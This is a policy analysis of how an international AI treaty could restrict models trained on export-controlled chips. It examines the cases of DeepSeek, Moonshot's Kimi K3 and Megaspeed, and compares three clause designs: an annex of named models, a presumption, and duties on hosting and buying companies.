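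The ban on contractors reaches well beyond government offices, because suppliers have to know what their software contains. Freshfields warns that compliance means checking both the origins and the ownership of an AI product. But section 1532 does not say whether it covers a model that an American company has fine-tuned from DeepSeek's weights. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a Senate proposal for the 2027 defence act that would settle this by covering models from ten Chinese developers and models "substantially derived" from them by fine-tuning, distillation, quantisation or merging. A House bill introduced in October 2026 would bar the whole federal government from buying software built on restricted models. Neither had become law by late November, when Congress was still working on the defence act (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill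 to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*).

All these measures identify a model by its developer. A treaty's members could instead use the same purchasing power to demand training records, and they would have more legal freedom to do this than to impose a general ban. GATT's equal-treatment rule exempts goods that governments buy for their own use, and the WTO's separate agreement on public procurement protects only suppliers from countries that have signed it, which do not include China.

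Rules can also be enforced against large private users. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, a congressional investigation asked three American companies, Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, about their use of Chinese models. Airbnb was using Alibaba's models in customer support, and DoorDash had approved several families of Chinese models. The answers were specific because these were well-known companies with legal departments. The investigators also concluded that the total use of Chinese models in the American economy was hard to track. A duty to declare models would therefore work for companies above a certain size and miss many smaller ones.

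Cloud providers could help fill this gap, since a company that serves a large model without owning chips has to rent them. The November 2026 rule on remote access already requires data centres to investigate who owns their customers, as VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports. A treaty could also require them to ask large customers which model they plan to run. The Diffusion Rule similarly advised cloud companies that were helping foreign customers train very large models to ask whether the customers meant to export the weights. But customers can lie, and cloud providers usually do not inspect the programs their customers run.

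### Closed models sold from abroad

Suppose a Chinese company keeps its weights secret and sells access from servers in China. A treaty member could forbid its own companies to pay for the service and order app stores to drop it. If the rule worked, customers would lose the model at once, because they never had a copy. If the company had released the weights instead, even it could not take back the copies people had downloaded.

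Anthropic's complaint about fraudulent accounts suggests that cutting off access is never complete. Zhou reports that Anthropic later tightened its controls and claimed that imitators could extract 90% to 99% less reasoning text. As the seller, Anthropic had its own logs and a strong interest in catching offenders. A treaty's members would have neither advantage when the seller was the company they were trying to exclude, and resellers could hide where the answers came from.

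If a company keeps its weights secret, officials also can't run any test that needs them. Behavioural tests are still possible but less reliable, because the company could give officials access to one model and customers access to another.

| What a government wants to do | Open-weight model | Closed model sold from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model | Any laboratory can, on its own computers | Only through the developer's servers |
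| Look for traces of the training chips | Possible, if training left them intact | Impossible without the developer's help |
| Cut the developer's income | Possible, but there may be little to cut | Possible, through payments and large customers |
| Withdraw the model from users | Practically impossible | Possible, apart from disguised access |

Officials have the best evidence about open-weight models, which they are least able to remove. They can block a closed model's sale until its developer documents the training, but they have no such leverage over an open-weight model already in circulation.

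### The objection that software cannot be stopped at the border

When the White House accused Moonshot of misusing American technology in July 2026, Semafor's technology editor objected that you "can't stop software at the border" and argued for stronger defences instead. The history of PGP and LLaMA supports that objection. A treaty to keep a published model off every computer in its members' territory would fail, and trying to enforce it might require intrusive monitoring of what people download.

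If the purpose of restricting models by the chips that trained them is to make staying outside the treaty less profitable, the rule can work without stopping every copy, as long as customers with large budgets comply. Most of them would, because they answer to auditors and insurers and could lose government contracts. Losing these customers would hurt a seller of closed models far more than DeepSeek, which published R1 for anyone to use and told Italy that it did no business there.

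Stronger defences would be useful whether or not a treaty restricted trade. They could protect a hospital or a power company from people misusing a model, even one its own government had banned. But they would not reduce the income that pays for the next training run, or give a country outside the treaty any reason to join.

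## DeepSeek and Moonshot as a test of the idea

No government has yet barred a model because of the chips that trained it. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are the best available test of what such a ban would do. Both are based in China and have users abroad, and American officials have accused both of training models on chips that the United States does not let China buy.

### DeepSeek, from the H800 to Blackwell

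DeepSeek says it trained DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800 chips. Nvidia introduced the H800 for Chinese customers after the first American chip controls of October 2022, according to BusinessLIVE's *Nvidia to delay launch of AI chip in China, say sources* (2023). It had to stop shipping the chip there when the United States tightened the rules a year later. Chinese companies could therefore buy H800s legally for about a year and keep using them afterwards. DeepSeek probably trained V3 in 2024, when new sales were already forbidden.

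DeepSeek itself reported the figure of 2,048 chips. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) could not confirm it independently, but calculated that DeepSeek's methods could reach the reported efficiency on that hardware. It found no technical evidence that the company had evaded export controls.

In August 2025, Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* reported that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train its next model on Huawei chips, which Chinese officials had encouraged it to use. That December, The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported that the company was using several thousand Blackwell chips.

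A senior Trump administration official made a similar claim to Reuters on 23 February 2026, saying that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips, probably in its data centre in Inner Mongolia (The Straits Times, *China’s DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*). The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. DeepSeek did not respond, and the Chinese embassy criticised export controls in general without addressing the allegation.

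The official also expected DeepSeek to remove any technical signs that it had used American chips. DeepSeek released V4 in April, and in November Will DePue of Unemployment Labs found traces of Blackwell chips in the starting weights of both V4-Flash and V4-Pro, so if DeepSeek did try to remove the signs, it missed some. His results support the official's claim about the type of chip but not the claim that the chips were in Inner Mongolia. The location matters because the United States allowed no Blackwell shipments to China. Chips in Inner Mongolia would almost certainly have got there unlawfully, whereas DeepSeek might have rented chips abroad legally.

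A committee of several US departments had already approved DeepSeek in 2025 for the Entity List, which names organisations that American companies cannot supply without a licence. But the Commerce Department never published the listing because the administration wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026).

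### Moonshot and Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Six days later Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science and technology office, accused the company on X of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. He also claimed that Moonshot had acquired servers containing Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, and used them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", as The Standard reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same day that he was considering sanctioning Moonshot and adding it to a trade blacklist.

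China's embassy rejected the accusations. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that K3's performance came from changes to the model's architecture, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. That reply denies the distillation but does not explain the servers in Thailand. The American government did not publish its evidence for either claim.

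According to Notebookcheck's *Kimi K3 and DeepSeek*, Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July. The release came five days after Kratsios's post and let DePue test the weights. He found that a GB200 or GB300 had created the starting weights, which fits Kratsios's claim about the hardware. The only public evidence for the claim about Thailand is still the government's own statement.

### The blacklisting of Megaspeed

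When the United States did act, it was against suppliers of computing power. Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation since 2024, had bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware and rented much of it to Alibaba, according to Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links*. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list in June 2025, according to a government statement of 17 November 2026 quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026).

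On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary Apex and five related companies to the Entity List. Apex had paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for computing capacity in Southeast Asia, according to a source in CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*. These were the department's first additions to the list since October 2025, and DeepSeek was not among them.

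The department cited a "significant risk" that the seven companies were or would become involved in diverting chips. It did not claim to have proved any diversion, and Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, pointed out that the department named no specific violation by Apex. Alibaba called the listing erroneous and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

BIS will now presume that it should refuse licences to supply these companies. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains that the companies may still be able to get some less powerful foreign-made chips, because the department left out a provision it had used against earlier Chinese targets. Malaysia said it would advise its data centres not to serve the seven companies.

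The listing has no effect on models. If Alibaba trained any of its Qwen models on Megaspeed's chips, an American company can still download and sell those models, even if a court later finds that Megaspeed was a smuggler.

### Four models under a simple ban

Suppose that China stays outside an AI treaty whose members bar any model trained mainly on controlled chips without the treaty's inspections. "Controlled" here means any type of chip that now needs an American licence to go to China.

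| Model | Hardware | How the developer got it | Evidence | Barred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800s | Date and seller undisclosed; sales to China were legal until October 2023 | DeepSeek's report; a Hopper fingerprint | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Blackwell (GB200 or GB300) | Unknown; a US official alleged a cluster in Inner Mongolia | The official's statement; a fingerprint, not yet confirmed on a physical chip | Yes, if the chips that started the model also trained it |
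| Kimi K3 | Blackwell (GB200 or GB300) | Bought, rented or both; allegedly used in Thailand | Kratsios's statement; a fingerprint, confirmed on a GB200 | Yes, on the same condition |
| LongCat-2.0 | "AI ASIC superpods" | Undisclosed | Meituan's statement; no Nvidia fingerprint | No, unless those chips are also on the list |

The ban would apply most clearly to V3, because DeepSeek disclosed the chips it used. Yet V3 is the only one of the three Nvidia-trained models with no serious allegation about how its developer got the chips. Officials would have to infer the hardware behind V4-Pro and K3, and rely on Meituan's own account for LongCat-2.0. A ban based on chip type would therefore give developers a good reason to stop disclosing their hardware.

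The treaty could instead define "controlled" by an unlawful sale or by unlicensed use. The last row adds a hypothetical future model to show how these two definitions differ.

| Model | Type of chip | Unlawful sale | Unlicensed use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Barred | Allowed, if DeepSeek bought the chips in time | Allowed, on the same condition |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Barred | Barred if smuggled chips trained it | Barred if smuggled chips trained it |
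| Kimi K3 | Barred | Barred if Moonshot bought the servers without a licence | Allowed if Moonshot rented them |
| LongCat-2.0 | Allowed | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| A 2027 model trained on a large rented cluster abroad, without a licence | Barred | Allowed, if the cluster's owner bought the chips lawfully | Barred |

Even the first definition must specify the date of the list of controlled chips it uses. V3 is barred under the current list, but it would be allowed under the one in force when Nvidia could still sell H800s to China.

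Kimi K3 is the hardest to classify. Until November 2026 a Thai company could generally buy GB300s without an American licence, but a company with a Chinese parent could not. If Moonshot acquired the servers itself, as Kratsios claimed, the sale was probably unlawful. If it rented them from a Thai owner, that was apparently legal at the time, although BIS now disputes the legality of some past rentals. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that the American government says Moonshot both bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds. K3 could then have been trained partly on unlawful chips and partly on lawful ones, and no public evidence gives the proportions.

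The rules on renting chips also changed between models. If Moonshot trained K3 on 2,000 rented chips in Thailand and trains K4 on the same chips next year without a licence, a treaty based on unlicensed use would allow trade in K3 but not in K4.

LongCat-2.0 is only "probably" allowed because Meituan's description does not name the chips' manufacturer. If Meituan used the Huawei Ascend chips that BIS warned about in 2025, an American official could treat them as unlawful, even though one Chinese company had bought them from another.

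### Leaking controls or continued dependence

These cases may show that chip controls leak too much to work. Cybernews' *China gained access to advanced AI chips, US intel chief says* reports that Jay Clayton, the American intelligence chief, said in November that allegations in a criminal case suggested China had gained access to restricted chips. Training also needs so few chips that even small leaks matter. Unemployment Labs estimates that training K3 took 2,000 to 3,000 chips, and cites a Wall Street Journal report that a project in Malaysia was installing about 36,000 Blackwell chips for the Chinese company ByteDance. If a control kept 90% of a cluster that size from Chinese developers, the remaining 3,600 chips would still be enough to train K3.

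"Leak" is a poor description of renting, though, because the US government knew for years that Chinese companies were renting Nvidia hardware abroad and allowed it. If K3 was trained on rented chips, it shows a gap in the law but not much about how well officials enforced it.

The other reading is that Chinese developers still depend on American chips. China has its own restrictions on importing Blackwell chips, so a company that used them there had to get around two governments, which it would have had little reason to do if Huawei's chips were as good. Saif Khan, a former White House official, told Reuters that Chinese AI companies' reliance on smuggled Blackwells showed a "massive shortfall" of Chinese-made chips. The newest readable models from five other Chinese developers match older Nvidia chips, not Chinese ones. LongCat-2.0 is the main counterexample, if Meituan's account is true.

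Both readings can be right, since a developer has no reason to smuggle chips it can do without. Leaks strengthen the case for a made-with rule because controls on chip sales have failed to stop the training. But the rule would have force only while developers depend on the restricted chips. A developer that can train an equally good model on domestic chips can comply by switching, and then sell the model to anyone. Switching is costly for now, so a ban would make DeepSeek or Moonshot choose between the better chips and customers in the treaty's markets.

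That choice will get easier as Chinese chips improve. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. If a treaty took five years to negotiate, those outside it might no longer need the chips that trigger its restrictions on models.

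Chip shortages may also have encouraged Chinese companies to publish their models' weights, the kind of release that a made-with rule handles worst. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* argues that scarce chips help explain these releases, and describes how Moonshot's service became very slow after it launched Kimi K2. If DeepSeek cannot get enough Nvidia chips to serve its customers, an American host can run the model for them.

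### Effects since the November rule

A week after the new American licence requirement for overseas data centres took effect, Reuters published the most detailed account so far of how Chinese developers were coping. The Business Times carried the report.

Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, had planned to release its flagship GLM-5.5 in November but missed the date. The new rule was only days old, so it cannot have caused most of the delay. A source blamed the delay partly on American companies' better safeguards against distillation, and said the rule could now push the release into early 2027 or later. Meanwhile, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model a quarter of the size planned for GLM-5.5.

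Moonshot is more exposed because it rents the computing power it trains on, mostly abroad. It usually leaves about six months between major releases. A source said Moonshot expected that gap to grow to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power, because Chinese data centres could not make up the difference. The source thought Kimi K4 might slip to around mid-2027.

These are forecasts from anonymous sources, who may want to impress American officials with the damage or excuse a late product. The forecasts also assume a complete loss of access, which has not happened. VOA reports that guidance dated 1 December gives some operators already serving Chinese customers until 17 February 2027 to get permission.

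However, some companies have already changed their plans. Moonshot abandoned a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information, and Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries, according to the Financial Times. Moonshot is now looking for computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. The rule would still apply to large clusters in Europe, as it does to those anywhere outside the United States, but Moonshot could rent smaller ones.

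If the delays occur, they will be good evidence of dependence on the chips. They will also weaken the argument for a made-with rule, because a government that can slow the next model by cutting off the chips has less need to bar the finished model.

### Why Washington did not bar the models

American officials considered restricting the models themselves. In 2025 the Commerce Department drafted rules that would have used supply-chain security powers against Chinese open-weight models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs blocking US access to Chinese AI models*. The administration dropped the rules because some officials thought they would slow American innovation. After K3's launch, officials discussed sanctions, putting the developers on a trade blacklist and banning American cloud companies from doing business with them, according to New York Times reporting summarised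 in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

American industry was divided. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell closed models, pressed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals, while executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta argued that open models speed up innovation and help defend against cyberattacks. The administration backed away from restrictions and tried instead to make American models more competitive. Many American companies were already using Chinese models because they were cheap and nearly as good as American ones. A ban would have immediately cost these companies money, while a control on chips in Malaysia has no direct cost to them.

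Diplomacy was another reason for caution. Industry officials expected no hard measures before President Xi's visit in September, and the Commerce official in charge of export controls had avoided blacklisting Chinese companies since late 2025. Megaspeed was a Singapore company, and by November members of Congress and Bessent were publicly complaining that the department had been too slow to list it.

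Supplier controls are also much easier to impose. The Commerce Department could list Megaspeed without prior notice once it found a risk, and every American exporter then had to comply. Listing DeepSeek would restrict what Americans could send to the company, but it would not by itself stop them from using weights they had already downloaded. Officials would have needed a new rule and evidence about V4-Pro itself to bar it for its training history, and the fingerprint results did not appear until seven months after the model's release.

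Officials therefore preferred to discourage use. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* reports that one source told Axios the approach was "slower and more durable" than a ban, and relied on procurement rules, threats of sanctions and public pressure on companies that use Chinese models. A joint report of 20 November from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) first recommends building an American alternative, then finding out which models companies are running.

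The options officials discussed over the summer mostly concerned security flaws, distillation and Chinese competition. A ban on those grounds would apply equally to LongCat-2.0 and Kimi K3, whatever chips trained them, so it would give Moonshot no reason to change its hardware.

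## How a treaty clause on models could be written

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) is the published treaty proposal closest to a rule that restricts models according to the chips that trained them. It suggests an International AI Organization that would certify countries for how well they regulate AI companies. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains "embody" AI from uncertified countries. The ban would depend on where a developer trained the AI, regardless of the chips used.

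Such a ban would cover far more than models. Under the proposed import standard, any AI involved in developing a product would have to come from a certified country, so a car could be banned because its maker had used a model from an uncertified country to design the brakes. Customs officers would face the same problem as the ozone panel, since almost any product might have been developed with such a model. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods.

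Their enforcement mechanism is more useful to treaty drafters. Punishing an outsider usually harms the states that do it, so each has a reason to leave enforcement to others. The organisation could therefore refuse to certify a country until it had written the import ban into law. A state that kept buying from outsiders would then risk losing access to the members' markets. The arrangement could still fail if a country with a large market left and others stopped enforcing the ban.

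*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes much stricter limits on training but no general import ban on models. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt progress towards AI far smarter than humans. The draft agreement would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of what DeepSeek-V3 took. Parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips to non-parties, and could also stop them from renting chips or using the parties' models over the internet. Like the American chip controls, these measures limit non-parties' access to technology without restricting what non-parties can sell.

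The MIRI draft has less need for an import rule because it assumes the United States and China will lead the treaty together. It also treats a large unauthorised training run anywhere as an attempt to build superintelligence. Parties could respond with trade restrictions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on the hardware. A ban on an outsider's models could be one of the milder steps.

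Two proposals concern models more directly, though neither depends on which chips trained them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that an agreement could limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research ability. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers what governments would have to do if catastrophically dangerous models already existed. One option is to verify that chips run only approved models, but monitors would have to cover even small clusters. The paper warns that this could be prohibitively difficult, and that preventing such models from being trained would take far fewer resources.

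### American bills and the developer's nationality

Bills in the US Congress would restrict models directly, but on the basis of nationality. Senator Josh Hawley's Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, introduced in January 2025, would ban imports of AI technology developed or produced in China. The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced that June, would have officials list AI from companies tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and generally bar federal agencies from using it. The Senate proposal for the 2027 defence act also starts from a list of Chinese developers.

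None of these measures would depend on which chips trained a model. A Chinese company could lose access to the market even if it documented every chip it had used, while an American company that trained a model from scratch on smuggled chips would keep its access.

### Three clauses and one test case

Treaty drafters could write a made-with rule in at least three ways. They could ban models by name in an annex, presume that large models from countries outside the treaty were made with controlled chips, or place duties on companies in the parties that host, run or buy such models. The numbers in this comparison are only examples.

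| Element | Annex | Presumption | Duty on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered product | Named models, altered copies, and paid access to either | Non-party models above 10²⁵ operations, and paid access to them | Business use or hosting of those same large models |
| Trigger | A vote to list the model | First sale in a party, or a regulator's notice | Public hosting, or spending over $1 million a year on the model |
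| Evidence | Hardware fingerprints, intelligence, chip sales records | Signed data-centre records for at least 75% of the operations | The developer's statement and the company's own inquiries |
| Burden of proof | On the parties that propose the listing | On the developer | On the company, to show that it inquired |
| Exemption | Research and safety testing | Research; older models; non-parties that comply with the treaty's limits | Individuals, researchers and small firms |
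| Removal | New evidence, or after two years without renewal | When the developer supplies the records | When a regulator accepts the developer's records |

All three would probably also need an exemption for military use. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that exemptions for defence and national security recur across the countries it studied.

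To compare the clauses, suppose a company in a country outside the treaty trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations. It runs 30% of them on smuggled Nvidia chips and the rest on permitted chips, but keeps no records. It publishes the weights and sells access to the model from its own servers. The treaty bars models with a direct share above 25%, so an official who knew all the facts would bar this one.

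Officials would not know the facts, including how much text the developer had used. If the model had 100 billion active parameters and officials thought it had learned from 15 to 85 trillion tokens, their estimate would be

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (15 to 85) × 10¹² ≈ 0.9 to 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The bottom of that range is below the 10²⁵ threshold. A clause with a compute threshold therefore has to specify whose estimate counts when a developer has no records.

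### Banning models by name

The core of an annex clause could be one sentence: "No party shall permit the sale of a model listed in the annex, or of access to it." Companies would know exactly which models they could not buy. But the parties would have to justify listing each model, and a developer without records would benefit because the parties would lack evidence against its model.

In the test case, a technical panel might find a Blackwell fingerprint in the weights. That would show which chips created the starting values, but not whether smuggled chips did 20% or 30% of the training. A panel that followed its standard of proof would probably leave the model off the list, and the annex would produce many wrongful omissions like this one.

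Wrongful inclusions should be rarer, unless the parties vote for political reasons. A government could support listing a foreign model because it competes with a domestic one. Requiring consensus would make such listings harder, but it would also let one friendly government block the listing of a model that deserved it.

The vote could easily take too long. The ban on goods made with CFCs would have needed about three years, whereas Moonshot followed Kimi K3 with K3.1-Pro in four months. The MIRI draft lets the head of the treaty's technical body change a compute threshold immediately if delay would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the treaty's executive council approves it. An AI treaty could list models provisionally in the same way.

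A recent American order shows how disruptive a sudden listing can be. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a government letter that required a licence before Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models could go to any foreign person anywhere. The company could not sort users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everybody. A second letter, on 26 June, lifted the requirement on the more specialised model for some trusted partners and the company's foreign employees. International access to the other model resumed on 1 July.

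That order controlled exports of American models, but an import ban could cause similar trouble for businesses that had built a listed model into their products. An annex should therefore include a transition period, and its exemptions should be ready before the first model is listed. It also has to cover altered copies of listed models.

### Presuming that controlled chips were used

A presumption would shift the burden of proof to the developer: "A party shall treat a covered model as made with controlled chips unless its developer proves otherwise." Baker and colleagues point to a precedent in nuclear non-proliferation, where inspectors may take a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. The comparison is imperfect because a state under nuclear inspection has usually agreed to be inspected, while a non-party to an AI treaty has not.

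One national regulator, or a joint office for all the parties, could decide the test case in about four months. It would send the developer its estimate of the training compute, allow 60 days for a reply, and then take another 60 days to check the developer's records. The MIRI draft gives governments only five days to answer each other's concerns, which would be too short for a company collecting records from several cloud providers. The regulator's estimate should stand unless the developer corrects it. The developer in the test case has no records, so the regulator would bar the model.

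Even with accurate records, the developer would have exceeded the 25% limit. To stay within it, the developer would need valid records for 3.75 × 10²⁵ operations on permitted chips, and it did only 3.5 × 10²⁵ on them.

The regulator would reach the right answer here without learning what had happened, and it would give the same answer even if every chip had been lawful. At first, the clause would often cover models it shouldn't, because developers would not have known which records to keep. This is the reason to exempt models published before the treaty took effect. The exemption would need a limit on further training, or developers would build new models on old ones. The MIRI draft sets this limit at 10²³ operations.

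An international register would make it easier for honest developers to prove compliance, because they could point to the registered chips they had used. In *Part III* of a series on tamper-resistant hardware, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose a register that covers chip factories, AI chips and data centres. It would not reveal stockpiles that owners had kept off it. But if the treaty presumed that large models were non-compliant unless valid records showed otherwise, a large model trained on those chips would still fail.

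Most of the models the clause would miss are those trained with less computation than the threshold. A company could train a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly three times DeepSeek-V3's total, entirely on smuggled chips and sell it freely. A lower threshold would cover that model but require records from many more developers.

The parties could also remove the word "non-party" from the clause and apply the presumption to every large model. Their own developers would already have records from inspected data centres, so complying should take them little extra work. This change would catch a domestic start-up that used smuggled chips and be easier to defend under trade law than a burden on non-parties alone.

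### Duties on hosts, clouds and large users

The remaining clause would bind only companies that the parties can reach: "A covered company shall ask the developer which chips trained the model, publish the answer, and pay the developer nothing until a regulator accepts its records." The proposal by Trager and colleagues already includes similar duties for large data centres, with a possible threshold of 1,000 chips. Operators would have to account for the chips they bought, turn away unlicensed developers, and report customers who trained the most advanced models or used them for high-risk purposes.

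In the test case, an American cloud company that wanted to host the published weights would write to the developer, get no useful answer and label the model "training hardware unknown". It could still offer the model, as long as it paid the developer nothing. A bank that bought access from the developer's own servers would have to stop. The developer would lose most of its large customers in the treaty countries, and nobody would have to track down copies of the weights.

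Each company would make the first decision, probably within weeks, and regulators might not audit it for a year or more. Companies would reach different answers about the same model. Some would drop any model with an unclear history because lawyers cost more than switching suppliers, so lawful models would lose customers too. Others would look into a model's history and fail to establish it, as many do under the American rule on conflict minerals.

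Those omitted would be small buyers, customers who paid through a reseller, and companies that did not know which model was in a product they had bought.

Parties could combine these clauses. The best combination is probably a presumption to decide whether a model's history is acceptable, with a duty on companies to stop payments when it is not. An annex could record those decisions publicly, so that a bank would not have to investigate a model that a regulator had already examined. For open-weight models, the clause should cover only payments to the developer.

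### Testing what the model can do

The parties could instead restrict models by capability, regardless of which chips trained them. Scher and colleagues would have preferred capability limits for training, but chose compute limits because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. An import rule avoids that problem because testers can examine a model by the time a company offers it for sale.

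A capability test directly measures how dangerous a model is, whatever chips trained it, and would apply equally to the parties' own models. Laboratories could test the open-weight model in the example within weeks, without help from its developer. If the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, that would be a far better reason to restrict it than its having been trained on smuggled chips.

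The test result could still be wrong. Scher and colleagues note that a new way of prompting an old model could greatly improve its performance, and anyone with the weights can fine-tune them after the test. Baker and colleagues add that even a perfectly verified score does not show that the test measures what worries governments.

A capability test would also not solve the treaty's competitive problem. If the model in the example passed, its developer could sell it throughout the parties' markets and spend the income on more smuggled chips.

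### Certifying the developer or its country

Safety certification could address that problem without tracing chips. Under the proposal by Trager and colleagues, an official would only have to look up whether the model came from a certified country. The model in the example would fail if its developer's country had no certificate, and the developer could only lobby its government. Country certificates would therefore be quick to apply but harsh on careful companies in badly regulated states. They would also admit a dangerous model from a certified country if that country's inspectors had missed it.

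Certifying individual companies would be fairer. A developer whose country had not joined the treaty could still sell its models if it let inspectors examine its data centres, security and safety tests. Its government might forbid this, but if it did not, the inspectors could see how the company trained its models, whereas a chip record would show only what hardware it had used.

Certification is the better choice if the parties mainly want outsiders to train under inspection, because it rewards them for doing so whatever chips they own. A made-with test is worth adding if the parties also want to make smuggled chips less profitable. The simplest way to write it would be as a condition of the certificate, requiring a developer that wanted to sell a large model to provide its safety records and show where it got the chips.
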